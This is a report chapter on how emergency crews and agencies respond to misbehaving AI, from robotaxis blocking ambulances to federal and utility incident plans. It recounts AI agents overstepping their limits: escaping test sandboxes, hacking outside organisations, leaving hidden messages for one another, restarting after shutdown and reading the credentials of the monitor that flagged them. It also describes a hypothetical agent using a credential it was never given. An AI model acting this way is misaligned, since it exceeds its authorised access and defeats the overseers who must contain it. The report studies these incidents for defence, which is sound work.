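Fire crews and police officers already deal with misbehaving AI systems on the street. For example, a robotaxi that stops in the wrong place may hold up an ambulance. Most of the recorded cases look like malfunctions rather than control incidents, because the cars drove badly but did not try to keep people from stopping them. The cases still show how crews with no software training cope with a machine whose operator is not at the scene.

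### San Francisco in 2023

In January 2023 San Francisco's transport authority asked the state not to let Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, run a commercial service across the city. It cited 911 calls about driverless cars that had stopped in traffic lanes for minutes or hours, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The fire department kept its own log of interference, and in August its chief, Jeanine Nicholson, put the count at 55 cases so far that year. Human drivers also block fire engines, so the log alone can't show whether robotaxis were worse.

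The same month, the state let Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, operate commercially around the clock. Within days there were reports of cars blocking emergency responders and freezing at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. At the time, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars in California, could only suspend or revoke a permit. It negotiated instead, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet.

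On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then moved off and dragged her 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging, and Cruise never got the permit back.

A crew at a similar scene should assume that a stopped car may move again and ask the company what the car did after the impact as well as before it. California requires each car to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but the disputed part of the Cruise case happened after the collision.

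### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was much smaller.

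The Assembly committee counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie finally contacted Waymo's chief executive himself to demand that the cars leave the streets. Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders around the world by then, but training is little help when dispatchers can't reach the company.

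According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's (SFCTA) account of a city hearing in March 2026, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire.

### The cases of 2026

*Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that Waymo cars had 13 incidents involving freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026. On 18 May alone, seven cars drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, according to recall documents quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on the software.

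A Waymo car blocked emergency vehicles at a deadly bar shooting in Texas, according to a headline linked from *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. The state has since moved to require licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

On 4 July dozens of Waymo cars stalled in traffic after San Francisco's fireworks. Several ran out of charge, and one drove over a lit firework and caught fire, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). KQED, the local public broadcaster, reported that more than 30 cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours.

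Four days later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, wrote to every developer of driverless cars. NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. It rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) pointed out that the letter named no companies or incidents. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many cases NHTSA had or how serious they were.

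In November the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways after new encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, calling the cars an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*. Its cars apparently still had trouble in freeway construction zones about five months after the recall.

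### What California now requires

California passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024, after complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials. The DMV adopted the detailed regulations on 28 April 2026. The duties concerning phone lines, voice links and exclusion zones took effect on 1 July 2026.

Suppose a fire engine finds a robotaxi blocking the street to a burning house. The crew should already have instructions, because every company has had to file a first responder interaction plan since 2018. The new rules require far more detail and a yearly update. The plan must explain how to recognise the car, approach it safely, tell whether it is driving itself, disconnect its power and get it out of the way. It must also give the company's emergency number.

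The crew then calls that number. The company must staff the line whenever its cars are on public roads, and someone who knows the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds. A firefighter beside the car can use a two-way voice link instead, with the same 30-second limit. The company's remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, let the firefighter move it, or move it as the firefighter directs. If the car has a manual override, police and firefighters must be able to use it, and the company must train them.

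The 30-second limit applies only to answering the call. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets no deadline for moving the car. A company that meets the limit won't leave a dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes, but the crew may still have to wait for the car to be moved.

In a larger emergency, an official can send the company an emergency geofencing message, which marks out an area that its cars must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet and must keep it in place for as long as the official specifies. The California DMV said in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that it may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars do not comply.

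The company's legal duty is only to issue the direction, so it could meet the two-minute limit while its cars were still stuck in traffic inside the zone. Commenters had objected that the draft went further than the law, and the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the department changed its definition to match the law.

A fire department also can't start using these messages in the middle of a wildfire, because the company has 30 business days after the department notifies it to supply what the department needs to send them. The phone, voice-link and geofencing duties apply only to vehicles under 10,001 pounds, although the same regulations allow heavy driverless trucks on the roads.

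Police can now write a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a car breaks a traffic law. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. The notice carries no set penalty. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, argued that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company. He said that keeping a tally of violations might be enough to change its behaviour.

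The DMV itself has a stronger new power to immediately cut a company's fleet, hours or area of operation if it finds an imminent hazard, without shutting down the whole service. In 2023 it had to ask Cruise to agree to such a cut.

### How well the arrangements have worked

The city's and Waymo's accounts overlap on some points and differ on others.

| Issue | San Francisco officials | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
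| Traffic in the power cut | Robotaxis stalled at dark intersections and in traffic lanes | The size of the outage was the main cause of the gridlock; slow answers to its cars added to it in some cases |
| Emergency vehicles in the power cut | Cars delayed an ambulance and blocked crews responding to two fires | Pausing the service kept its cars from obstructing emergency vehicles at the peak of the recovery |
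| The phone line | Response times were unacceptably slow and unreliable | A surge in requests from cars delayed its answers; it has since trained hotline staff further and begun to rank problems by urgency |
| Moving stalled cars | This isn't the city's job | Agrees that it has relied too much on first responders |
| 4 July | Stalled cars delayed traffic | Batteries died while the cars sat in heavy traffic |

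The city's evidence on the power cut is better than Waymo's because the city gave specific cases and times. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many cars each remote worker handled, or when it would have more staff. Companies must now report to the DMV how many minutes each immobilised car stood in the road and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

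There is little public evidence yet on how well the new rules work. They had been in force for three days on 4 July, and answering the phone promptly could not have moved a car with a flat battery that day. A week later, San Francisco's first responders were still raising concerns about blocked routes and delays, and a city supervisor wanted to fine the companies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* describes a federal bill on hotlines and responder training that a local congressman, Kevin Mullin, announced at the end of the month.

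The city has since taken preventive steps. Transit officials barred Waymo from much of the waterfront for Fleet Week in October (Barmann, 2026, *Tuesday Morning Topline*). In November, Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service before heavy rain and very high tides (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Keeping cars out of an area is easier than clearing them from gridlock. But officials arranged both measures in advance, so neither tested the two-minute order in a live emergency.

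### What carries over to other AI systems

An emergency contact would help with almost any AI system, provided the person who answers can see what the system is doing and has the power to act. A water utility could write the 30-second standard into its contract with a developer. Such a line can still fail if too many people need help at once. Waymo had enough remote staff for ordinary days, but during the power cut a large part of its fleet needed help at the same time. If the same agent failed at ten utilities on one night, the developer's emergency desk could face a similar queue, so it needs a way to take calls about danger to life first.

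The interaction plan is also worth copying. For a pump-scheduling agent, it could be a two-page sheet explaining how to tell whether the agent or a person is running the pumps, which switch puts them under manual control, what will then happen to the pressure, and whom to call. A crew could follow it without knowing what had gone wrong. The switch would protect the pumps without stopping the agent.

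Exclusion orders are harder to adapt to software agents. Officials and companies can use the same street map to define an area, and a robotaxi generally goes where its company sends it. For a software agent, somebody would have to define the "area" by listing accounts, networks and machines. An instruction to stay out may not be enough. OpenAI's agents had already broken out of the space they were supposed to stay in, so the operator would have to enforce the order by cutting off access.

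Much of California's approach depends on features particular to robotaxis. A robotaxi is in plain view and has a licence plate. Waymo builds the driving software, runs the service and, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), owned every car covered by the recall, so one call reaches both developer and operator. In the water case, the hospital's fire department would not know that a city utility's agent was involved. Waymo also needs a state permit, which gives the DMV power over the company that no agency is likely to have over a pump scheduler. Even with these advantages, California took almost three years after the fire chief's count of 55 to set up a phone line with a time limit.

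## What do CISA and the national cyber plans cover?

When an AI agent leaves a hospital short of water, local crews can bring in tankers and run the pumps by hand. Because the agent reached the pumps through a computer network, somebody will probably also call CISA or the FBI. Those agencies work from directives, plans and guides that the government has issued since 2016. Most of these documents were written with hackers in mind, and they vary widely in how well they fit an incident in which nobody attacked or instructed the agent.

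### The federal directive and the national plan

In July 2016 President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 41, *United States Cyber Incident Coordination*, which divides the work of responding to cyber incidents among federal agencies. It binds those agencies but not companies, cities or states. It defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, the information on them, or the infrastructure they control. The definition doesn't require an attacker. In the invented water case, the agent's changes to the neighbouring district's pumps would qualify.

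For any cyber incident, the directive sets out kinds of work that go on at the same time:

- *Threat response* is the FBI's job. Investigators collect evidence, work out who is responsible, link related incidents and look for ways to disrupt the threat.
- *Asset response* now falls to CISA. Its staff help victims protect their systems, and look for other organisations at risk.
- *Intelligence support* comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.
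- *The victim's own response* keeps its service running. If the victim is a private company, the government usually stays out of this part.

Further arrangements apply to a "significant" incident, which is one likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations or the economy, or to the public's confidence, civil liberties, health or safety. Agencies rate incidents from zero to five, and a rating of three or more is significant. A few hours of low pressure in one district would probably fall short. Ten districts with the same failing agent might qualify, because agencies can count related incidents together, but only if somebody noticed the connection. The scale also has a column for the intended consequence of the activity, from defacing a website to causing physical damage. Responders would struggle to fill in that column if the agent was trying to save electricity rather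 than cause harm.

In a significant incident, the agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, as they did in December 2020 after Russian hackers entered federal networks through software from SolarWinds. The group coordinates federal work and can bring in companies, but it has no power of its own to make a developer switch off an agent.

The Department of Homeland Security turned the directive into the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* in December 2016. The plan adds roles for states and companies but isn't a step-by-step manual. In December 2024 CISA released a draft update for public comment. The draft divides the work into two phases, detection and response, and gives organisations outside the federal government a clearer way to take part.

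The directive and plan would be most useful in a control incident for connecting the parties. OpenAI and Hugging Face took a week to discover that they had the same incident. Linking incidents is part of the FBI's job, but although Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI, the link came from OpenAI's phone call. The directive also tells federal responders to generally let the victim decide when to notify other companies and the public. That is sensible when a company has just suffered a break-in, but it could delay the response if the only company able to stop the agent hasn't been told.

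### CISA's playbook for federal agencies

The closest thing to a federal checklist is CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), which President Biden had ordered in May of that year. It applies to civilian federal agencies and to contractors that run systems for them, but anyone else may use it too.

An agency uses the incident playbook when it has confirmed malicious activity and has either declared a major incident or can't yet reasonably rule one out. Staff investigate how far the intruder has got, then contain the damage by isolating machines, blocking connections and changing administrators' passwords. CISA tells them to weigh the effect on services and on evidence before they act. They then remove whatever the intruder left behind, restore the systems, watch for a return and review what happened. CISA expects to hear from them early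 and coordinates with them throughout.

CISA excluded from its playbook incidents that staff believe result only from unintentional behaviour, such as an employee putting classified information on the wrong system. CISA was writing about people, but the exclusion probably also covers an agency that knows its own AI agent has gone wrong. The agency is unlikely to know that on the first day. An agent that uses stolen credentials looks malicious, so staff would probably start the playbook and take most of the containment steps before they found the cause.

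RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026), a post on a consultancy's blog, goes further, arguing that the four phases of NIST's older guide assume a human adversary, that the federal playbooks inherited this assumption, and that containing a model means correcting its behaviour. The point about containment is overstated. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents with the same steps it would have used against people, and retraining a model is slow and can usually be done only by its developer. The criticism is stronger for recovery, because rebuilding a server does little good if the same agents then start again, as they did at OpenAI.

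### NIST's general guide

NIST published its first guide to incident response in 1991 and the first edition of SP 800-61 in 2004. According to slides that Nelson showed at the May workshop, the 2004 edition helped organisations set up incident response as a new function. The third revision, published in April 2025, treats response as part of an organisation's whole cybersecurity strategy. It is meant for every organisation's response team, but is voluntary for private companies. It recommends outcomes and leaves the exact steps to more specific playbooks.

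A misbehaving agent fits NIST's general definition of a cybersecurity incident. The first half of the definition covers an event that endangers information or an information system "without lawful authority". The second half, which NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) reproduces in a footnote, adds any violation of law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies. The pump agent used a credential nobody had given it, which would violate almost any utility's security policy, so a response team could open an incident before knowing whether there was an attacker.

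The guide offers less beyond that. Besides victim and deceiver, the only role Nelson's slides list for AI is a "force-multiplier" that runs an attack or helps detect one. In the last two roles, the AI works for an attacker or a defender, which leaves out an agent pursuing its own reading of a task. Nelson also noted that the third revision doesn't assume that defenders use AI, and asked what example incidents would justify new guidance. Two months later, OpenAI's agents caused such an incident, and Hugging Face's investigators needed an AI model to read the logs.

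### CISA's AI playbook and the exercises behind it

CISA wrote its first AI-specific playbook through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with companies and other governments. The *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* came out in January 2025, after two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented emergency. SecurityWeek reported that more than 50 AI experts from government and industry met for the first exercise at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, in June 2024. The second took place in San Francisco that September.

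The exercises were mainly about who should tell whom what. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists goals such as finding chances to share information, examining how companies respond to a multistage AI incident, and spotting weaknesses in their plans and the government's. In the second exercise, AI companies tested a draft of the playbook with infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems. A water utility with a pump-scheduling agent would be that kind of operator.

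The playbook is voluntary. It asks companies to report AI cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities to CISA, suggests what details to include, and explains how CISA will check the information, pass it on and coordinate a response. Its promises to protect what companies share depend on a 2015 law. Geller (2026) reported in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that associations of infrastructure operators were pressing Congress in November to renew that law for another ten years.

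The approach is limited because it defines an incident in terms of harm to the AI or to something that depends on it. The first exercise's definition, which SecurityWeek quoted, covered incidents that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of "the AI system", of any other system "enabled and/or created by the AI system", or of information stored on them. An incident also had to disrupt the system's behaviour enough to require intervention. The playbook kept the same basic definition.

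In the water case, nobody has stolen the pump agent, corrupted it or knocked it offline. The systems in trouble belong to the neighbouring district, and no AI created or enabled them. An agent that exceeds its instructions has arguably lost its integrity, but to security staff, loss of integrity normally means tampering. The playbook would fit much better if someone had planted an instruction in a maintenance ticket, because the agent would then have been tampered with. The city utility could still call CISA about its agent, and CISA would almost certainly listen, but staff who checked the definition first might decide they had nothing to report.

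### From the AI Action Plan to the October practices

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which called for including AI in federal incident response. It told NIST to work with industry on standards, response frameworks and the portable kits that response teams take to a site. It also called for revising CISA's 2021 playbooks to account for AI systems and to require agencies' security chiefs to consult their chief AI officers. This would help in a control incident because the AI officer is more likely to know what the agent was supposed to do.

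NIST held its workshop ten months later, with more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia and elsewhere. It published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621. NIST's summary of the report covers misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks on AI, a much wider scope than the JCDC playbook's. Most of the remedies NIST listed are still to come. They include an update of SP 800-61, new resources for model developers, and work on monitoring, evidence and sharing incident information.

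Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes were possible. In mid-October, NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten key practices, two weeks before NIST released the workshop report.

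### The ten practices

The practices apply to control incidents and near-misses, so they cover almost exactly what the JCDC playbook leaves out.

#### Prepare: practices 1 and 2

The first practice is to design and implement technical controls. An agent should have only the access its task requires, and clear instructions about what is out of bounds. It should connect to the network through a monitored gateway, and if possible only to approved destinations. The agencies recommend single-use machines and limits on how agents communicate with one another. They tell organisations to map every place where an agent could leave something that remains after its run ends, and every way it could copy model weights or run a model unobserved. Such a map would include OpenAI's package server, where the agents kept their message board.

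Some of the controls are for use during an emergency. Each organisation should have a policy that matches defined scenarios with responses, software that can enforce that policy automatically, and a quick way to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity. The agencies warn designers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit" weaknesses. A stop button is therefore a poor safeguard if it relies on the agent's cooperation or sits on a machine the agent can change.

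The agencies advise organisations to test these controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them, but to use AI testers only where a mistake couldn't harm critical systems. A water utility following this advice would test its stop mechanism on a copy of the pump controls and keep AI testers away from the real ones.

Practice 2 is to prepare the organisation and its staff. Staff need clear signs to look for, criteria for deciding what counts as an incident, and a way to score its severity. They should rehearse detection, response, recovery and reporting. Written criteria might have led OpenAI's on-call staff to stop the run after the port sweep in June, and a drill would have shown whether the criteria worked.

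The same practice calls for giving outsiders a way to report an incident and for partnering with independent auditors. Johnson reported that critics say OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on small research groups such as METR and Redwood Research for audits, and ask why they don't use established incident-response firms. A research group may be better at explaining why agents acted as they did, while a response firm is better equipped to find what the agents left on a server. OpenAI used both kinds of organization after the Hugging Face break-in.

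#### Detect: practices 3 and 4

Practice 3 is to monitor for unexpected activity, and practice 4 is to validate and secure the monitors. According to Johnson, the agencies advise against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Following that advice would be a considerable change for the industry. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading companies relied almost entirely on AI for monitoring because of the volume of data. People can't read it all, so a realistic arrangement would combine AI monitors with fixed technical limits and human checks on the most serious alerts.

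Monitors also need protection from the agents they watch, because an agent that can log in to its own monitor may be able to silence its alerts. In July, OpenAI's agents read the credentials for the tool that had raised the alarm about them.

#### Respond: practices 5 and 6

Practice 5 is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. This can conflict with the advice to use single-use machines, because such a machine disappears when its run ends, along with any logs not yet copied elsewhere. An operator should therefore send the logs to separate storage while the agent is still running.

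Keeping evidence helps little if nobody examines it. OpenAI kept a copy of its package server's storage that probably contained the agents' message board, but the leaders who let tests resume didn't know about the board at the time.

If the tanks are low, a utility should save what it can in a few minutes, such as the agent's recent commands and a list of its credentials, and then protect the water supply.

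Practice 6 is to mitigate and shut down undesired activity. Johnson wrote that, under the guidance, companies should have shutdown policies that govern when to take a model or a test offline. A company that has settled this beforehand doesn't have to debate it during an emergency.

A shutdown policy must also identify what staff need to shut down. A list of every running copy, every saved version and every credential an agent holds would have shortened OpenAI's ten-day search. The pump agent's operator needs a similar list, but perhaps only the developer knows where else the model is running.

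#### Recover: practice 7

Practice 7 is to verify and strengthen containment before the agents resume work. OpenAI's restart in early July best shows why, because agents were back on the internet within a day. The company could first have run a few agents under close watch to see whether they could still reach the internet or leave messages for one another. Similarly, the pump agent could recommend schedules for a few days while people ran the pumps.

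The agencies want executives to be briefed on the risks and then be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. This works for a restart, which can nearly always wait for a meeting, but less well for an emergency pause. The alert of 19 July, for example, reached OpenAI at about five on a Sunday morning in California. With the automated responses in practice 1, software or on-call staff can stop the agent at once and leave executives to decide when to restart it.

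#### Report: practices 8, 9 and 10

The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. All are voluntary here, although separate laws require some reports. Responders should generally tell affected parties first, because they may still have an agent in their systems or stolen passwords in use. In the water case, the city could have called the district to end the search for a hacker and explain which settings to check.

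The operator may not know whom its agent has affected, as OpenAI did not at first. In that case, the operator could notify the government before it has a full list of victims and ask whether anyone has reported something similar.

CISA's reporting form could be used to match the two sides. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the form now accepts details from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods that hackers use. The catalogue describes behaviour such as a port sweep or the use of a stolen password, so a victim can fill in that part without knowing whether a person or an agent was responsible. The catalogue is less useful when an agent harms someone by misusing access it was supposed to have.

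### Do victims have a script?

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objected that the October practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The text supports much of this objection. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the practices to help "the frontier SI industry", and all ten are tasks for the organisation whose agent misbehaved. The practices mention victims as outsiders who may send that organisation a report, and as affected parties it should coordinate with.

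NSA (2026) announced the practices to a wider audience, urging all organisations that use AI to adopt them. It said that control incidents can happen at any stage, including after a system goes into service. That audience would include the city utility but might not include the neighbouring district, which may not use AI.

On the other hand, victims already have plenty of guidance for ordinary break-ins. The October text acknowledges that an AI agent can cause a cybersecurity incident at another organisation, and NIST's general guide applies to such incidents whatever their cause. On 30 November CISA added an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", tools that let attackers use AI agents to break into networks. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that CISA found these tools let attackers work faster and hit more targets, but don't change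 their methods or the weaknesses they exploit. The next day the FBI promoted its own six-step programme, Countershift. Both are about hostile people, but a defence against a fast AI attack should also work against an agent that uses the same methods without being told to.

CISA and the FBI, with the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, have also published advice on how affected organizations should communicate with the public during outages of computer and industrial control systems, as ExecutiveGov reported. One of the cases behind the advice involved no attacker. In November 2025, Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, suffered a failure that also took down its public status page, and its staff at first misidentified the cause, according to an expert quoted by Security Magazine. A water district with a misbehaving AI agent in its controls could easily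 have the same two problems.

Victims lack help with the part of an incident that involves someone else's AI. In a self-check for companies, SANS, a security training organisation, asks whether their plans cover a vendor's internal test that breaches their systems. Such a plan would need to include whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its customers. SANS also asks whether companies could switch to an AI model they control if their provider refused to examine the evidence, as happened to Hugging Face.

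Few organisations are likely to have good answers. Hengesbaugh wrote in *Thought for the week* (2026) that many have tested plans for cyberattacks but few have updated them for AI incidents. He recommended an industry framework, the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), which separates the responsibilities of companies that provide AI from those of companies that use it. A customer could use that division when negotiating a contract, but a victim without a contract could not.

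Parnes is therefore right about the hardest part of the victim's job, finding the operator and getting the agent stopped. The reporting channel in practice 2 helps only victims that already know which company to contact. On 13 July, Hugging Face would have had to try every major developer in turn. CISA could do much of this work for victims by taking one description of the agent's behaviour and sending it to all the developers at once. It already works with many of them through JCDC, but it would still need a wider definition of an AI incident and someone on duty at weekends.

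It is less clear whether CISA has the capacity to respond. *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026) reported that the agency was rolling back services that support critical infrastructure. *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026) reported that in November the agency still had only an acting chief, who told senior leaders in a memo to apply a new set of priorities to every decision. Neither report gives the number of people who could answer a call about a runaway agent. A utility would be unwise to rely only on calling CISA.

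### What each document covers

| Document | Whom it is for | What sets it off | What it provides | An agent with no attacker behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential Policy Directive 41 and the national plan (2016; draft update 2024) | Binds federal agencies; the plan also guides states and companies | A cyber incident, with extra steps for a significant one | Lead agencies and a coordination group | Covered if it endangers computers or what they control |
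| CISA's federal playbook (2021) | Civilian federal agencies and their contractors | Confirmed malicious activity that is or may be a major incident | A checklist from detection to review | Probably excluded once staff know the cause |
| NIST SP 800-61, revision 3 (2025) | Any organisation's response team | A threat to systems or information, or a breach of security policy | Outcomes to aim for | Usually covered, with no steps specific to agents |
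| JCDC AI playbook (2025) | Voluntary partners of CISA | Harm to an AI system or to systems that depend on it | Advice on sharing information and coordinating | Mostly outside the definition |
| Ten key practices (October 2026) | Voluntary; mainly companies that train or test agents | A control incident or near-miss | Practices from preparation to public reporting | Covered for the operator, with little for the victim |

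## What do the plans for power, water, hospitals and markets cover?

The federal cyber plans mostly leave plant operations to the owners, who follow their own industry's rules and habits, most of which predate AI agents. How well those rules would work when an AI agent takes an action nobody instructed depends on what triggers the plan, who makes the decisions, and how the service continues once staff stop using the automated system.

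### How much control AI has today

Most of the power industry's publicly documented AI advises people rather than operating equipment. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) describes utilities using it to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that machine learning can give control-room staff recommendations in real time. EPRI (2026), the industry's research institute, offers a tool that sorts alarms by urgency and answers operators' questions in plain English. Such a tool could cause harm without controlling any equipment if it ranked a critical alarm too low.

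AI may soon do more than advise grid operators. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that in July the US Department of Energy was funding AI tools to manage grid operations as well as to support operators. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi), a set of slides from a national laboratory, lists automating repetitive tasks among AI's roles in the control room.

Regulators are still finding out which AI systems utilities have installed. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). The uses already known include inspections, outage modelling and customer service (King, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*). One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct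 what an AI system had read and done, or why. Without that record, a utility would struggle to tell whether it had had a control incident.

The hypothetical pump-scheduling agent therefore has more control than most of the AI that utilities are known to use. Stock trading is more automated than utilities are. Software has placed most stock orders for years, although much of it follows fixed rules and does not plan its own steps.

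### Electricity

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards for the high-voltage grid, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) makes them binding. The current version of the cyber incident standard, CIP-008, covers attempted break-ins as well as successful ones (FERC, 2019). Its replacement takes effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

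The replacement, NERC's *CIP-008-7*, requires a power company to have a response plan with named roles, test it at least every 15 months, and write down any lessons within 90 days of a test or real incident. The company must notify CISA and the industry's information-sharing centre within an hour of determining that an incident is reportable, or by the end of the next day if it was only an attempt. Companies whose computers could have only a low impact on the grid are exempt, though another NERC standard gives them lighter duties.

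The plan starts with a "cyber security incident", which NERC defines as "a malicious act or suspicious event" that breaches or disrupts, or attempts to breach or disrupt, certain grid computers or their protections. Georgoulis's *Cyber Security Incidents* sets out the definition for companies in Texas.

Suppose a power company uses an agent to schedule its large batteries, and one evening the agent starts charging all of them at peak demand, which its limits forbid. Staff would probably find this suspicious and start the plan if the agent had used another system's password to get around the limits, but they might see only a bad decision if it had used its own valid access. It is also unclear whether an event still counts as "suspicious" once staff know there was no intruder.

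The reporting rules have a similar gap. NERC asks for the functional impact, the "attack vector" and the level of intrusion, as far as the company knows them. A company could describe the batteries' effect on the grid, but might have nothing to enter for the other two. The one-hour deadline starts with the company's own determination, so a long argument about the cause would delay the report.

NERC's critics have complained about this kind of gap for years. Control Global's *Why won’t NERC identify control system incidents as being cyber-related?* (2025) argued that a cyber incident need not be malicious, and that a skilled attacker can make an attack look like an equipment fault. Defining incidents by what happened to the equipment would avoid having to settle the cause first, but it would probably also include many ordinary breakdowns, so NERC has a fair reason to be careful.

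Grid operators can act to protect the power supply without waiting for anyone to declare an emergency. NERC's *Standard IRO-001-4 Reliability Coordination* applies at all times and requires a reliability coordinator, a control centre that watches over the grid across a wide region, to act when the grid's reliability is at risk. The coordinator can act directly or give instructions to the companies that run power stations and lines. The companies must comply unless the instruction is physically impossible or would break safety, equipment or legal requirements, and they must tell the coordinator if they can't carry it out.

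In the battery case, the coordinator could order the company to stop charging without knowing why it had started. This is the clearest emergency authority in the four sectors. But NERC's list of companies that must obey does not include AI developers or cloud hosts. If the battery company could not stop its agent, it would have to tell the coordinator, and a crew would have to disconnect the batteries on site. The industry does prepare for losing its computers. Other NERC standards require backup for a lost control centre and plans for restarting the grid after a blackout.

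### Water

CISA wrote the *Incident Response Guide for the WWS Sector* (2024) for water and wastewater systems with the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). More than 25 organisations from the sector contributed. Its main purpose is to explain what federal help a utility can get at each stage of a cyber incident and how to report one.

The guide uses the four older phases of incident response. According to *Cybersecurity Incident Response Guide for Water and Wastewater Systems*, a summary by the engineering firm AE2S, utilities should prepare by writing a response plan and getting to know others in the sector who work on security. During detection and analysis, they confirm the incident and report it. In the third phase, the utility contains the problem using its own plan while federal agencies handle shared messages and help with repairs, according to Water Finance & Management's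 *CISA, FBI, EPA issue response guidance for cyber incidents*. Afterwards, the utility keeps the evidence and reviews its response.

The utility therefore makes the operational decisions, and how well it copes depends on its plan. CISA's *Incident Response Guide Water and Wastewater Sector* (2024) acknowledges that many utilities have limited resources and must put keeping the water running ahead of cybersecurity, and that no single solution would suit them all. A small utility with no security staff may have a plan that is little more than a list of phone numbers.

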